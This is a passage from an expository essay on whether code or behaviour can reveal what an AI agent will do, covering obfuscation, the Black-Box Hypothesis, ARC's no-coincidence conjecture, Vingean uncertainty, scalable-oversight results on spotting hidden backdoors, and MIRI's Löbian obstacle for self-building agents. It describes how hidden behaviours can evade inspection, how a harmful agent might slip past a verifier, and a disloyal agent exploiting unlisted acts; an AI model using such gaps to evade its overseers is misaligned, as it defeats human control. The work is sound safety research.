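Someone who can only run C will almost certainly never try α, so C will look like a program that always returns 0. Someone who has the text of C can tell the difference by giving it to D, which returns 1 for C and 0 for a program that really does always return 0. Rewriting C doesn't prevent this, because D runs the text it receives and will return 1 for any text that does what C does.

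Barak and colleagues combine the two into a single program and build a more elaborate version for *circuits*, which are finite networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. A reader can quickly reconstruct the original circuit from any circuit that does the same thing, but a tester who can only run it can't feasibly learn even one particular bit of the original. Like most of modern cryptography, this version assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

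So code can contain usable information that no feasible amount of testing would reveal. But Barak and colleagues designed these programs so that their code would reveal it, and they call the example "somewhat contrived". An ordinary program does not come with a D that exposes its hidden information. Cryptographic work has also shown that even inspecting a network cannot feasibly uncover some hidden behaviours.

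### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Barak and colleagues wondered whether Rice's theorem might have a counterpart for finite programs. A checker can decide any semantic property of a circuit with n input bits by trying all 2^n inputs, so the counterpart can't be about decidability. Whether a circuit outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0 is a semantic property, and running the circuit once answers it, so the counterpart also can't be that every interesting semantic property takes a long time to check.

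They noticed that in this easy example the code isn't needed. So they conjectured that if a fast method can decide a semantic property of every circuit by reading it, another fast method can decide the property just by running the circuit and knowing its size. (Both methods may use random choices, as long as they are usually right.) They called this the "scaled-down Rice's theorem", and it later became known as the *Black-Box Hypothesis*.

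The work on obfuscation provides a special family of circuits whose secrets a reader of the code can find but a tester can't. Barak and colleagues show that, if one-way functions exist, the hypothesis is false in a version that allows methods to work only on circuits of a promised kind. Their result leaves open the original hypothesis, which concerns methods that must answer correctly for every circuit.

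Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, describe the original hypothesis as still a major open problem. A proof is out of reach for now because it would also prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, someone reading a circuit's code could quickly tell whether it ever outputs 1. Someone who could only run the circuit might need about 2^n runs, because there might be only one input that gives a 1. Reading the code would therefore be faster than running the circuit, so the hypothesis would be false.

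Chapman and Williams prove versions for weaker readers, such as circuits with a fixed number of layers of gates, which can't determine whether a long string of bits has an odd number of 1s. The proof starts with one circuit that has the property in question and another that lacks it. For any string, one can write a new circuit that computes whether the number of 1s is odd, then behaves like the first circuit if it is and like the second if it isn't. A weak reader that could determine whether the new circuit has the property could therefore determine whether the number of 1s is odd, which it can't do. So such a reader can't decide any interesting semantic property, with or without the code. The argument resembles the proof of Rice's theorem, but replaces the halting problem with a question that is too hard for the weak reader.

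They also explain a result of Russell Impagliazzo and others about properties that depend only on how many inputs make a circuit output 1. For these properties, reading the circuit has no advantage over running it if and only if no family of reasonably small circuits can determine whether a given circuit ever outputs 1. Most researchers expect that no such family exists.

Even if the full hypothesis were proved, reading the code could still help someone who has one program to check. Take a circuit with 300 inputs that outputs 1 only if its first input is both on and off. A reader can quickly see that it never outputs 1, while a tester would have to try all 2^300 input combinations to be certain. The hypothesis allows this because the reader relied on a feature of this circuit rather than a method that works for all circuits.

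### Reasons for coincidences

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a more hopeful conjecture, that if a network never does something one would expect it to do sometimes, there may be a reason in its weights that someone could write down and a reader could check. The conjecture draws on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

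Eric Neyman of ARC states a precise version for reversible circuits in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). These circuits never turn two different inputs into the same output. Each takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits, and the property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit would almost never have this property. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so the expected number of such cases is about a thousand. If the outputs were random, the chance of having none would be about 1 in 10^445. A circuit with the property therefore needs an explanation.

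ARC's *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a fast procedure V that takes a circuit and a reasonably short string of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit that has the property, some advice makes V accept.
- For at least 99% of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice serves as the explanation. If NP equalled coNP, every circuit with the property would have a short proof of it, and the conjecture would follow easily. Refuting the conjecture would therefore also prove that NP and coNP are different, which seems as far out of reach as proving the Black-Box Hypothesis. Since most researchers doubt that NP equals coNP, ARC asks for less than a proof. V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property, as long as this is rare among random circuits.

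A reader of an agent's code would need more than the conjecture provides. Even if good advice exists, finding it could still take far too long. V can also accept circuits that lack the property, so its acceptance is evidence of some unusual structure in the circuit, not a guarantee of the property. And the limit on these mistakes covers only random circuits, so someone who wanted to get a harmful agent past V could look for a circuit that V wrongly accepts.

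## Predicting an agent more capable than its reader

None of the obstacles so far depends on the agent being intelligent. Antihydra is a Turing machine with six states and no goals, yet nobody knows whether it halts. Another, more ordinary worry is that an agent better at planning than the reader of its code will do things the reader would never have thought of.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem early in his career, when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes a recollection in which the editor John Campbell turned him down, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is a genius, but still has to think up whatever the genius does.

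### The chess argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, applied the idea to chess in blog essays from October 2008. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI theory, later restated the argument using Deep Blue as the example, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

If a weak chess player could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, she could make those moves herself and play as well as Deep Blue. Since she doesn't play that well, she can't predict all its moves. Deep Blue's programmers wanted a program that played better than they did, so they had to give up knowing all its moves in advance.

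Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. *Vingean uncertainty* is the resulting state of mind. As people become more convinced that a chess program is strong, they become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win.

The condition about perfect play matters in games like noughts and crosses, which anyone can learn to play perfectly. No program can find a better move there than a well-prepared child would, but the child may still be unable to predict which of several equally good moves a program will choose.

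Under this argument, the weak player can still predict many individual moves. If Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal reply, she knows what it will play. A player can also be unpredictable without being strong. A grandmaster can't predict a beginner's exact moves, because there are many ways to play badly.

### Programs that always halt

Vinge's principle is independent of the halting problem. A chess engine with a time limit always produces a move, so the question "Will this engine move its queen in this position?" is decidable by running the engine. A weak player still has difficulty predicting the answer without running it.

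Vinge's principle also depends on the reader's ability. A stronger engine might predict most of Deep Blue's moves and explain what was wrong with the others. By contrast, no algorithm solves the halting problem, however capable the reader. The undecidability of some question about programs is therefore not evidence that people can't predict a superintelligence, and Vinge's principle is not evidence that nothing about a superintelligence is provable.

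### Predicting by running the code

A commenter on Arbital's article objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. The objection is correct, and the article allows for it by saying that people can't make such predictions "without machine aid". But doing this on paper is impractical. If an engine examines 100 million positions before it moves, and a person needs a minute for each, predicting one move would take about 190 years.

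A reader with a computer can predict the engine's move by running a copy of it, given the complete code, the same position, the same random numbers and as much computing time as the engine has. The reader could then beat Kasparov by playing the copy's moves, as the chess argument predicts, but would not have become a better chess player. The reader still has no way to foresee the move with much less work than the engine does.

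An agent in the world is harder to test in advance than a chess engine, because its inputs aren't known ahead of time. An auditor can run a copy of the pension fund's agent on last year's share prices or on a thousand invented markets, but not on next Tuesday's prices. The auditor can also feed the copy each day's prices as they arrive and hold the real agent's orders until the copy has finished. This predicts the orders exactly but delays them.

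Even an exact prediction may not help much. Suppose running a copy of the agent shows that it will sell all its shares in a shipping company at 10:14. The auditor still has to judge whether the sale is a good idea, and someone who can't find good trades may not be able to recognise one.

### A program that defies its predictor

Seth Lloyd, a physicist, uses a bounded version of the halting proof to show that there is no general shortcut. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, considers programs that answer yes-or-no questions within a time limit, and counts silence at the deadline as "no". His limit depends on the length of the program and the question, but suppose here that it is an hour. Let `predict` be a program that is supposed to say what any such program will answer to any question. Someone can then write:

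```
defy:
    read a program p
    if predict(p, p) = "yes", answer "no"
    otherwise answer "yes"
```

Now run `defy` on its own text. If `predict` finishes comfortably within the hour, so does `defy`, and its answer is the opposite of the prediction. So a `predict` that is never wrong must sometimes take about as long as the programs it predicts. (Lloyd says strictly longer, but copying the text and reversing the answer take a few steps, so the exact bound is slightly lower.)

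Unlike the halting problem, this question is decidable, because a slow predictor can run p for an hour and report the result. Lloyd notes that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who devised the bounded argument, showed how to compute the answers that contradict the predictor in time proportional to the square of the time limit.

Lloyd proves that a method for predicting *all* deciders must be slow on *some* of them. He uses this result to try to explain why people feel free even if physics determines their choices, and concludes more broadly that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. The proof doesn't support that broader conclusion, because some deciders are easy to predict. For example, if a program calculates for fifty-nine minutes, discards the result and answers "no", a reader can predict its answer in a second. Whether a reader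 can find a shortcut for a particular disclosed agent depends on the agent.

### Whether both sides can have enough time

The philosopher Michael Scriven had already tried to prove something stronger, that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), he imagines someone who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. This person has all the predictor's information and can work out what follows from it before choosing. If the information implied that they would choose the left-hand door, they would work this out and choose another. Scriven concludes that the predictor can't rationally derive a correct prediction, however good the information.

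In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson (1966) identified a hidden assumption in Scriven's argument, which they called the Compatibility Premise. Scriven assumes that the predictor has enough time to predict the avoider and that the avoider has enough time to repeat the prediction. Each is possible separately, but they may not be possible together, because how much calculation one side needs depends on how much the other does.

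Suppose the only way to find out what a program will do is to run it, and that running a copy takes slightly longer than running the original. If the agent may calculate for an hour, the auditor needs a little over an hour to predict its choice. But the agent needs more time than the auditor has to repeat the auditor's calculation, so they can't both predict each other. If the agent has one hour and the auditor two, the agent runs out of time while simulating the auditor and falls back on a default choice, which the auditor sees. If the agent has three hours instead, the auditor runs out of time before it can predict the agent's choice.

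So for every predictor there is an avoider it can't predict, and for every avoider there is a predictor that can predict it. Scriven needed a single avoider that defeats every predictor, but the existence of one doesn't follow. Lewis and Richardson also consider an avoider with no limit, who postpones the choice until the predictor has finished. They reply that if the avoider can be unlimited, the predictor can be too. Unless the Compatibility Premise is true, neither would ever stop, and they don't accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

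Time limits determine whether an auditor can predict an agent or the agent can defy the prediction, and the auditor may be able to set those limits. The auditor should also keep the prediction secret, because an agent that has been told what it will do needs very little computation to do something else.

Scriven himself allows that vaguer predictions are safer. Nobody can falsify the prediction that the person will choose one of the available options.

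### Whether most programs allow a shortcut

My simplifying assumption about the auditor would need changing if programs generally allowed shortcuts, so it matters how common they are.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls behaviour that allows no shortcut *computationally irreducible*. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, point out that he illustrates the idea with examples but doesn't define it exactly. They conjecture that a universal machine can reproduce the output of most other machines only by some form of step-by-step simulation, however much time it takes. The universal machines in standard textbooks work this way, but Krumm and Müller could not settle whether all universal machines must.

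If the conjecture is true, predicting an agent's exact choices usually requires recreating its reasoning in some form. But a safety proof can work without exact outputs, as the even-or-odd analysis did.

### Predicting from past behaviour

A theorem by Shane Legg concerns a predictor that sees only a program's past output. The program prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and the predictor guesses each digit before it appears. The predictor *learns* the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. The *complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

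Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows that every predictor guesses every digit of some binary sequence wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and printing the opposite of its guess for each digit in turn. The program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

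A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n itself. If it were much simpler, the sequence built to defeat it would also have a complexity below n, so the predictor would have to learn that sequence too. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because the program generating the sequence can estimate the probability of each guess and print the less likely digit. Legg also proves that predictors of roughly the required complexity exist, and that the result still holds for measures of complexity that count computing time.

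A complex agent can still be easy to predict. Suppose a program prints a million random-looking digits from a stored list and then prints 0 forever. The program is very complex, but a predictor that always guesses 0 is right about every digit after the first million.

Legg links powerful predictors to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a formal system that proves only true statements could prove, for some very large n, that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Someone could then write a short program that searches for such a proof and makes the same predictions as the program it finds. This search program would contain little more than the formal system and the number n, but any program that predicts this well must be far longer. So once n is large enough, the system cannot prove that any particular program is this powerful, even though such programs exist.

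Legg's main theorem is less discouraging for a reader who has the code, because his predictors have only black-box access and must already contain the information they need about the program. Disclosing the code gives the reader that information. Even a very simple reader can then run a complex program and copy down its output, so the remaining obstacle is the time this takes.

### What a weak player can know

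The weak player can know quite a lot about Deep Blue without predicting a single move. Many chess engines have roughly this form:

```
list the legal moves in the present position
give each move a score
play the move with the highest score
```

The engine can play only a move on the list, whatever happens on the second line. To prove that it never plays an illegal move, the weak player has to check the code that makes the list and the code that chooses from it, and confirm that the scoring can't alter either. This proof works even if the scoring involves a neural network with a billion weights that nobody understands. Some recent chess networks propose the moves themselves. The proof doesn't work for them unless the designers add a check that rejects illegal moves.

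Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives another example. A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock over the board, because it has no way to.

The belief that Deep Blue will win rests on evidence about what the program aims at and how well it plays. It isn't a theorem, since Deep Blue sometimes loses. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) compares it to the belief of a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but confidently predicts the destination.

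Arbital shows how odd this knowledge is with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. In each position, the weak player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Her predictions for the next move are the same for both opponents, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

The player should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which program makes it. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that Deep Blue will give up its queen. Deep Blue will do so only if its search rates that move above all the others, so if it happens, she has probably missed something and is in trouble. RandomBlue gives up its queen 1% of the time whether or not the move is any good, and it usually isn't.

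These predictions depend on knowing the agent's goal. The passenger assumes that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough and knows the city. A reader can test the skill and knowledge of an agent that offers to manage a pension fund, but its goal is in doubt. A reader who expects a strong chess engine to win should, by the same reasoning, expect a skilled embezzler to get the money. An unexpected share purchase might come from a loyal manager that has noticed something useful to the fund, a disloyal one that has noticed something useful for its own ends, or a fault in the program.

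Vingean reflection is reasoning about whether to trust an agent whose exact actions one can't predict. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers could justify the belief that it was trying to win by reasoning about how it searched through possible games. Their advantage was that people had written that search and could read it. A trained network's aim isn't written in any line of code, so a reader has to infer it from the weights or from behaviour.

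### Safety as legality and safety as good judgement

Some safety requirements, like the rules of chess, apply to each act separately. Examples are "never pay anyone without the trustees' approval" and "never hold more than a tenth of the fund in one company." A program can check whether an act obeys these rules from the act and the current state of the accounts. A reader can prove that an agent obeys them even if the agent is far better at investing than the reader, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted acts.

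Other requirements are like judging whether a chess move is good. "Never make an investment that leaves the pensioners worse off" depends on later events in the world, which the code doesn't contain. "Never mislead the trustees" depends on what the trustees will believe. An agent could ruin the fund through a series of approved payments, just as a chess player can lose by making legal moves.

Some requirements lie between these two. "This move does not allow checkmate within two moves" is about the future, but a computer can check it by trying every continuation. A similar requirement for a fund might be that no single day's trades can lose more than a fixed amount. Someone can prove this if the agent trades only in assets whose possible losses have a known limit.

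The gap in ability matters again when people choose the rules. A stronger chess player can't find a new legal move, because the rules of chess are complete, but nobody can list every act that could harm a pension fund. A reader who forbids unapproved payments may not have considered that the agent could lend out the fund's shares, or persuade the trustees to approve something foolish. The agent can't break the proof, but the proof covers only the acts the reader thought to forbid, and a more capable agent is more likely to find the others.

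### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that readers won't be able to cope with a more capable agent just by recognising good work that they couldn't have done themselves. He says people can't inspect a very capable system's output and determine whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on a world we only partly understand. He also claims that no output is both checkable by people and powerful enough to make the world safe from such systems.

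Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky is probably wrong and certainly overconfident, because checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it in practically every field of research and development. He was thinking particularly of contributions to AI safety research, and he thinks people could assess an AI system's proposal for a better way to train or examine other systems.

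John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objected to the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He suggests people get this idea from thinking about NP problems. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. Writing one is trivial, but whether an arbitrary program halts is undecidable.

The example is correct, but it gives the checker an unnecessarily hard task. Someone who asks for a halting program can accept only programs with an obvious reason to halt, as the eBPF verifier does. This approach depends on whether the producer can supply such reasons along with the work, and whether the checker can do without work that lacks them.

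A chess move can be much easier to check when the engine also supplies its reasons. Suppose each side always has 30 legal moves, and an engine reports that its next move forces checkmate by its fifth move at the latest. A checker who is given only the first move and tries every continuation must examine up to 30^8 final positions, about 656 billion. Finding the move by the same method would take only 30 times as long. If the engine also supplies its planned answer to each possible reply, the checker only has to try the opponent's choices, which give at most 30^4, or 810,000, lines of play. No such list is available for a quiet move that a strong engine merely rates as slightly better than the alternatives.

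Results since then have varied widely with the kind of output. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models of different strengths play games in which one model oversaw another. They estimated that oversight of a model rated 400 points above the overseer on a chess-style scale would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but about 10% of the time in a game where the overseer had to detect a backdoor hidden in code. The second result suggests that a reader would struggle to spot hidden behaviour by looking through a stronger agent's code, though it comes from particular games and models.

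Formal mathematics supports Christiano more strongly. The Google DeepMind system that analysed six-state machines in 2026 had to guess a rule for each machine, but Lean had an exact statement to check against, so it could verify the proof that the rule was exact.

The verification competition of 2026 shows a similar difference within one task. Anyone can confirm an "unsafe" verdict by running the network on the input that the tool gives as evidence, but a "safe" verdict comes without evidence, so they have to trust the tool. If the tool had to provide a proof that a separate program could check, they would need to trust it much less, even if it remained far too complicated to trust.

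## Trusting another agent's reasoning: Vingean reflection and Löb's theorem

An agent could also attach a proof to each of its decisions. Suppose the pension fund's agent makes a trade only when it has a formal proof that the trade is safe. A reader who can't predict any of the trades might still learn from the code that the agent never trades without such a proof, and conclude that all its trades will be safe. The step from having a proof to being safe is harder to justify than it looks, and much of the theory of Vingean reflection is about it.

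Most of this theory comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. The reader of the code is usually an agent about to build a successor. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says people will probably build a system that creates a superintelligence, rather than specify one directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasons about the ones it builds. According to the agenda, present methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general in charge of a whole war would be a different problem, because the general would have far more freedom to come up with unexpected strategies.

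### An agent that acts only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the basic model in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action achieves a fixed goal G. In our example, G is that the fund never runs out of money. The agent has an exact description of its world, so it may be able to prove statements like G.

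Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, separate the part that finds proofs from the part that checks them. In simplified form, their agent is:

```
agent:
    ask the suggester for an action b and a proof
    if it is a valid proof in T of "if the agent does b, then G", do b
    otherwise do nothing
```

The suggester can be very clever and untrustworthy, because the third line discards any suggestion without a valid proof. We assume doing nothing is safe, because the money then stays in the bank.

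Now suppose the suggester proposes that the agent build a successor and hand the fund over to it tomorrow. The successor runs the same program with a better suggester. The builder needs a proof of "if I build this successor, then G". By Vinge's principle, it can't work out everything the successor will do, so it has to reason about all the successor's possible actions at once. Arbital describes this as a rule that a successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases like "for every action b". The natural argument has three steps:

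1. The successor either does nothing or does some b for which it has a valid proof in T of "if the successor does b, then G".
2. If T proves "if the successor does b, then G", then that statement is true.
3. So whatever the successor does, G.

The builder can establish the first step by inspecting only the few lines of the successor's code that check proofs. The second step is about T rather than the code. It belongs to the *soundness schema* of T, the set of statements "if T proves S, then S", one for each sentence S.

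The builder needs the schema for proofs that nobody has found yet. If it already had the successor's proof about a particular action, it could check that proof and accept the conclusion as a theorem of its own, without the second step.

### Löb's theorem

If the builder also uses T, it can't prove every instance of the schema. One instance is "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this instance is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent T can't prove that.

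The builder might hope to manage with other instances, such as those about the fund. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this out. It applies to any formal system T of the kind Gödel considered:

*If T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.*

T therefore proves an instance of its own soundness schema only when it also proves the sentence S, so the instance is useless.

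To prove the theorem, suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Let U be T with the added axiom "S is false". U proves that T doesn't prove S, because if it did, S would be true. But if T doesn't prove S, then U is consistent, since a contradiction derived from "S is false" would give a proof of S in T. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside U, so U proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, U is inconsistent. So "S is false" leads to a contradiction in T, and T therefore proves S.

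Suppose the builder could prove in T that the second step holds for every action open to the successor. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove "if the successor does b, then G" for every such action b, including giving the whole fund to a stranger. So the builder could justify trusting its successor in this way only if T already proved that G holds whatever the successor does.

A consistent formal system cannot prove its own soundness schema, so in the simplest design an agent that acts on proofs can't justify building an agent with an equally strong proof system. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The agent also can't justify leaving itself in charge, which Fallenstein and Soares treat as rewriting itself into an identical agent.

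The obstacle has little to do with Rice's theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff note in a footnote that a designer may restrict itself to programs it can understand, so it doesn't need a method for judging every possible successor. Here the builder fully understands the successor's checker but still can't finish the proof.

Knowing the code may even be part of the problem. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a related result, that an idealised truthful machine capable of arithmetic and self-reflection can't know both that it is truthful and what its own code is. William Reinhardt conjectured and Timothy Carlson proved that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, as long as it doesn't know which code. Carlson's result doesn't apply to an agent that reads its successor's code and recognises it as its own.

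### A builder three levels up

A builder doesn't face the obstacle if its system is stronger than its successor's. Let T0 be ZFC, the usual set theory. Let T1 be T0 with the soundness schema for T0 added as axioms, and define T2 from T1 and T3 from T2 in the same way.

Suppose the builder checks proofs in T3 and the successor checks them in T2. The builder reads the code and finds that the successor acts only on proofs in T2. For each sentence, T3 has an axiom saying that if T2 proves the sentence, it is true. So the builder can take the second step of the argument and prove that building the successor achieves G.

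In the same way, the T2 agent can build one that uses T1, and the T1 agent can build one that uses T0. The original builder doesn't have to think about these later agents, because building one is another action that the T2 agent may take if it finds a proof. The T0 agent can still buy and sell shares, but it can't use this argument to build another agent like itself. It can, however, build simpler machines that it can verify without relying on the soundness of their reasoning, such as a program that makes only approved payments.

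Fallenstein and Soares start from T7, which allows seven rewrites. They note that all these systems are consistent if a certain very large infinite set exists, which set theorists usually assume to show that ZFC is consistent. The starting level can also be much higher than seven. An agent that started from T10000 and used one level every working day would run out of levels after about forty years.

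This makes the finite chain look like a good practical solution, as an anonymous reviewer suggested when the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, assessed MIRI's work. Soares (2016) replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that finite approaches help in a sense. But he says MIRI's aim is to find out why the best available models of abstract reasoning fail when they refer to themselves, even on an imagined computer the size of Jupiter, and not to run such agents, for which it could just pick a big number. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff likewise did not claim that the difficulty would prevent anyone from building AI. The problem with the chain seems to be that every improvement to the agent requires a weaker system of mathematics.

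Fallenstein and Soares show that the same difficulty affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that this is better than staying the same. They also find that the machine can't prove that any alternative is strictly better than staying the same. Such a proof would have to show that the unchanged machine would do worse, but the machine can't rule out that its own proof system is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the unchanged machine might happen to accept a proof in favour of the best possible policy.

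### The procrastination paradox

Using a self-referring definition to add the soundness schema for T to T itself produces an inconsistent theory, by Löb's theorem. The theorem doesn't explain what would be wrong with an agent that fully trusted its equals, but Fallenstein and Soares do so with an example.

An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or leave it for the next day, when an identical agent will be in the same position. The agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that it will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed and that it doesn't need to press it today. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

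Giving each agent a different system doesn't help if each system still proves the full soundness of the next. In a 2013 note, Yudkowsky presents a theorem to this effect by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. To see why, take an endless series of systems T1, T2, T3 and so on, each of which proves the soundness of the next, and an agent for each day:

```
agent n:
    search at length for a proof in T(n+1) that some later agent presses the button
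    if the search succeeds, do nothing
    otherwise press the button
```

In Tn we can prove that agent n or a later one presses the button, because either agent n presses it or T(n+1) proves that a later agent does, and T(n+1) is sound. This short proof works for every n. So T(n+1) proves that agent n+1 or a later one presses the button, and agent n finds that proof and does nothing. The same happens every day, so no agent ever presses the button, and all the systems prove something false.

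Such systems can still be consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed a series of them that is consistent if ZFC is. These systems have only *nonstandard models*, which contain extra "numbers" that come after 1, 2, 3 and all the other ordinary ones. In a nonstandard model someone does press the button, but on a day numbered by one of these extra numbers, after every day that could ever arrive.

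An agent that uses plain ZFC and doesn't assume its own soundness can't justify waiting in this way, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the procrastination paradox. *a simple model of the loebstacle* explains that the strongest remedies for the obstacle are inconsistent and that weaker ones can lead to endless postponement.

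### Settling for safety

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes an endless series of systems that works for goals that are safety properties, such as "the fund never makes an unapproved payment", but getting the button pressed is not a safety property.

If a system that includes basic arithmetic is consistent, it never proves a false safety claim, so we can trust its safety proofs without assuming that it is sound. Suppose the system proves that a program never makes an unapproved payment, but the program makes one at step 5,000. The system can also prove that this payment happens, by following the program for 5,000 steps, so the system is inconsistent.

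Each agent therefore needs to prove only that its successor's system is consistent. Fallenstein's system T(n) consists of ordinary arithmetic and one extra axiom: "If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T(n+1) is consistent." A computer can check whether any particular n encodes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no number does, so each T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent. But ordinary arithmetic can't prove the general statement that no number encodes such a proof.

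We still need to know that these systems are consistent. Suppose ZFC were inconsistent, and let n be the number of the first proof of a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tn would then have no effect, so Tn would be ordinary arithmetic. The system before it would be arithmetic plus the statement that arithmetic is consistent, and so on back to T0. ZFC can prove that all of these are consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T0 is consistent", or equivalently "if T0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent". If T0 really were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that by writing out the contradiction, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T0 is as well, and a similar argument covers the later systems.

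These systems allow an endless chain of agents, each of which builds the next and proves that it will respect a goal such as "do not destroy the world". Each system is slightly weaker than the one before, but Fallenstein shows that from some point on they are all equal by a standard measure of mathematical strength. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up rewards over time, provided that later rewards count for less in a suitable way.

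### One system for every agent

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a method called *parametric polymorphism*, in which the builder and all its successors use the same system. The system contains a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms don't specify. One version has an axiom for each statement S(κ): "If this system proves S(κ) and κ is greater than 0, then S(κ − 1) is true." For the statement "0 = 1", the axiom means that the system is consistent if κ is greater than 0. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because the system can't prove that κ is greater than 0.

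Suppose each agent acts only on a proof that its action will lead to no harm for κ days, counting today. The builder sees from its successor's code that the successor will follow the same rule from tomorrow. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom implies that the successor will cause no harm for κ − 1 days. If building the successor also does no harm today, there will be no harm for κ days. The builder has proved what its rule requires, and its successor can use the same argument to build another agent.

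Someone outside the system can confirm by induction that all its theorems are true for every value of κ. If κ is 0, the extra axioms have no effect, so they are true. If all the axioms are true for one value, then so are all the theorems, and this makes the axioms true for the next value. So the agents cause no harm on any day.

This system blocks procrastination. To leave the button unpressed, an agent would have to prove that someone will press it today or within the next κ days, which is false when κ is 0 and nobody presses it today. The method can't handle goals with no time limit, because every goal must be defined by what happens within a number of days that depends on κ.

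Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented related ideas in HOL, a widely used program for writing and checking proofs. Soares quotes a reviewer of their paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, who pointed out that they hadn't tried the implementation on a self-updating program, and that it seemed to lack a working checker, inside HOL, for the proofs such a program would produce. Soares agreed, and reported that the follow-up project was slow because HOL needed more development. He said the aim was to show that a useful amount of self-reference is possible in practice, and to encourage the people who write verification tools to prepare for systems that change themselves. He added that nobody at MIRI intended to build practical AI systems out of theorem provers.

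### Probabilities instead of proofs

Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but in the abstract quoted in MIRI's *New report*, they defend proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. A probabilistic agent can be 99.9% sure that T is consistent without contradiction, because Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what T can prove, not how confident an agent can be.

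Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out a probabilistic version of self-knowledge in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). Their idealised reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about its own probabilities. If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the reasoner is certain that it does.

This rule remains consistent even for sentences designed to produce contradictions. Let L be the sentence "the reasoner gives L a probability below 50%". If the probability of L were below 50%, the reasoner would be certain of that, and so certain of L. If it were above 50%, the reasoner would be certain that L is false. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability is exactly 50%. The reasoner knows that the probability is extremely close to 50% but can't tell whether it is slightly below. So the reasoner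 can know its own probabilities as precisely as it likes, but not exactly. However, no computer could carry out this reasoning in full, and Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

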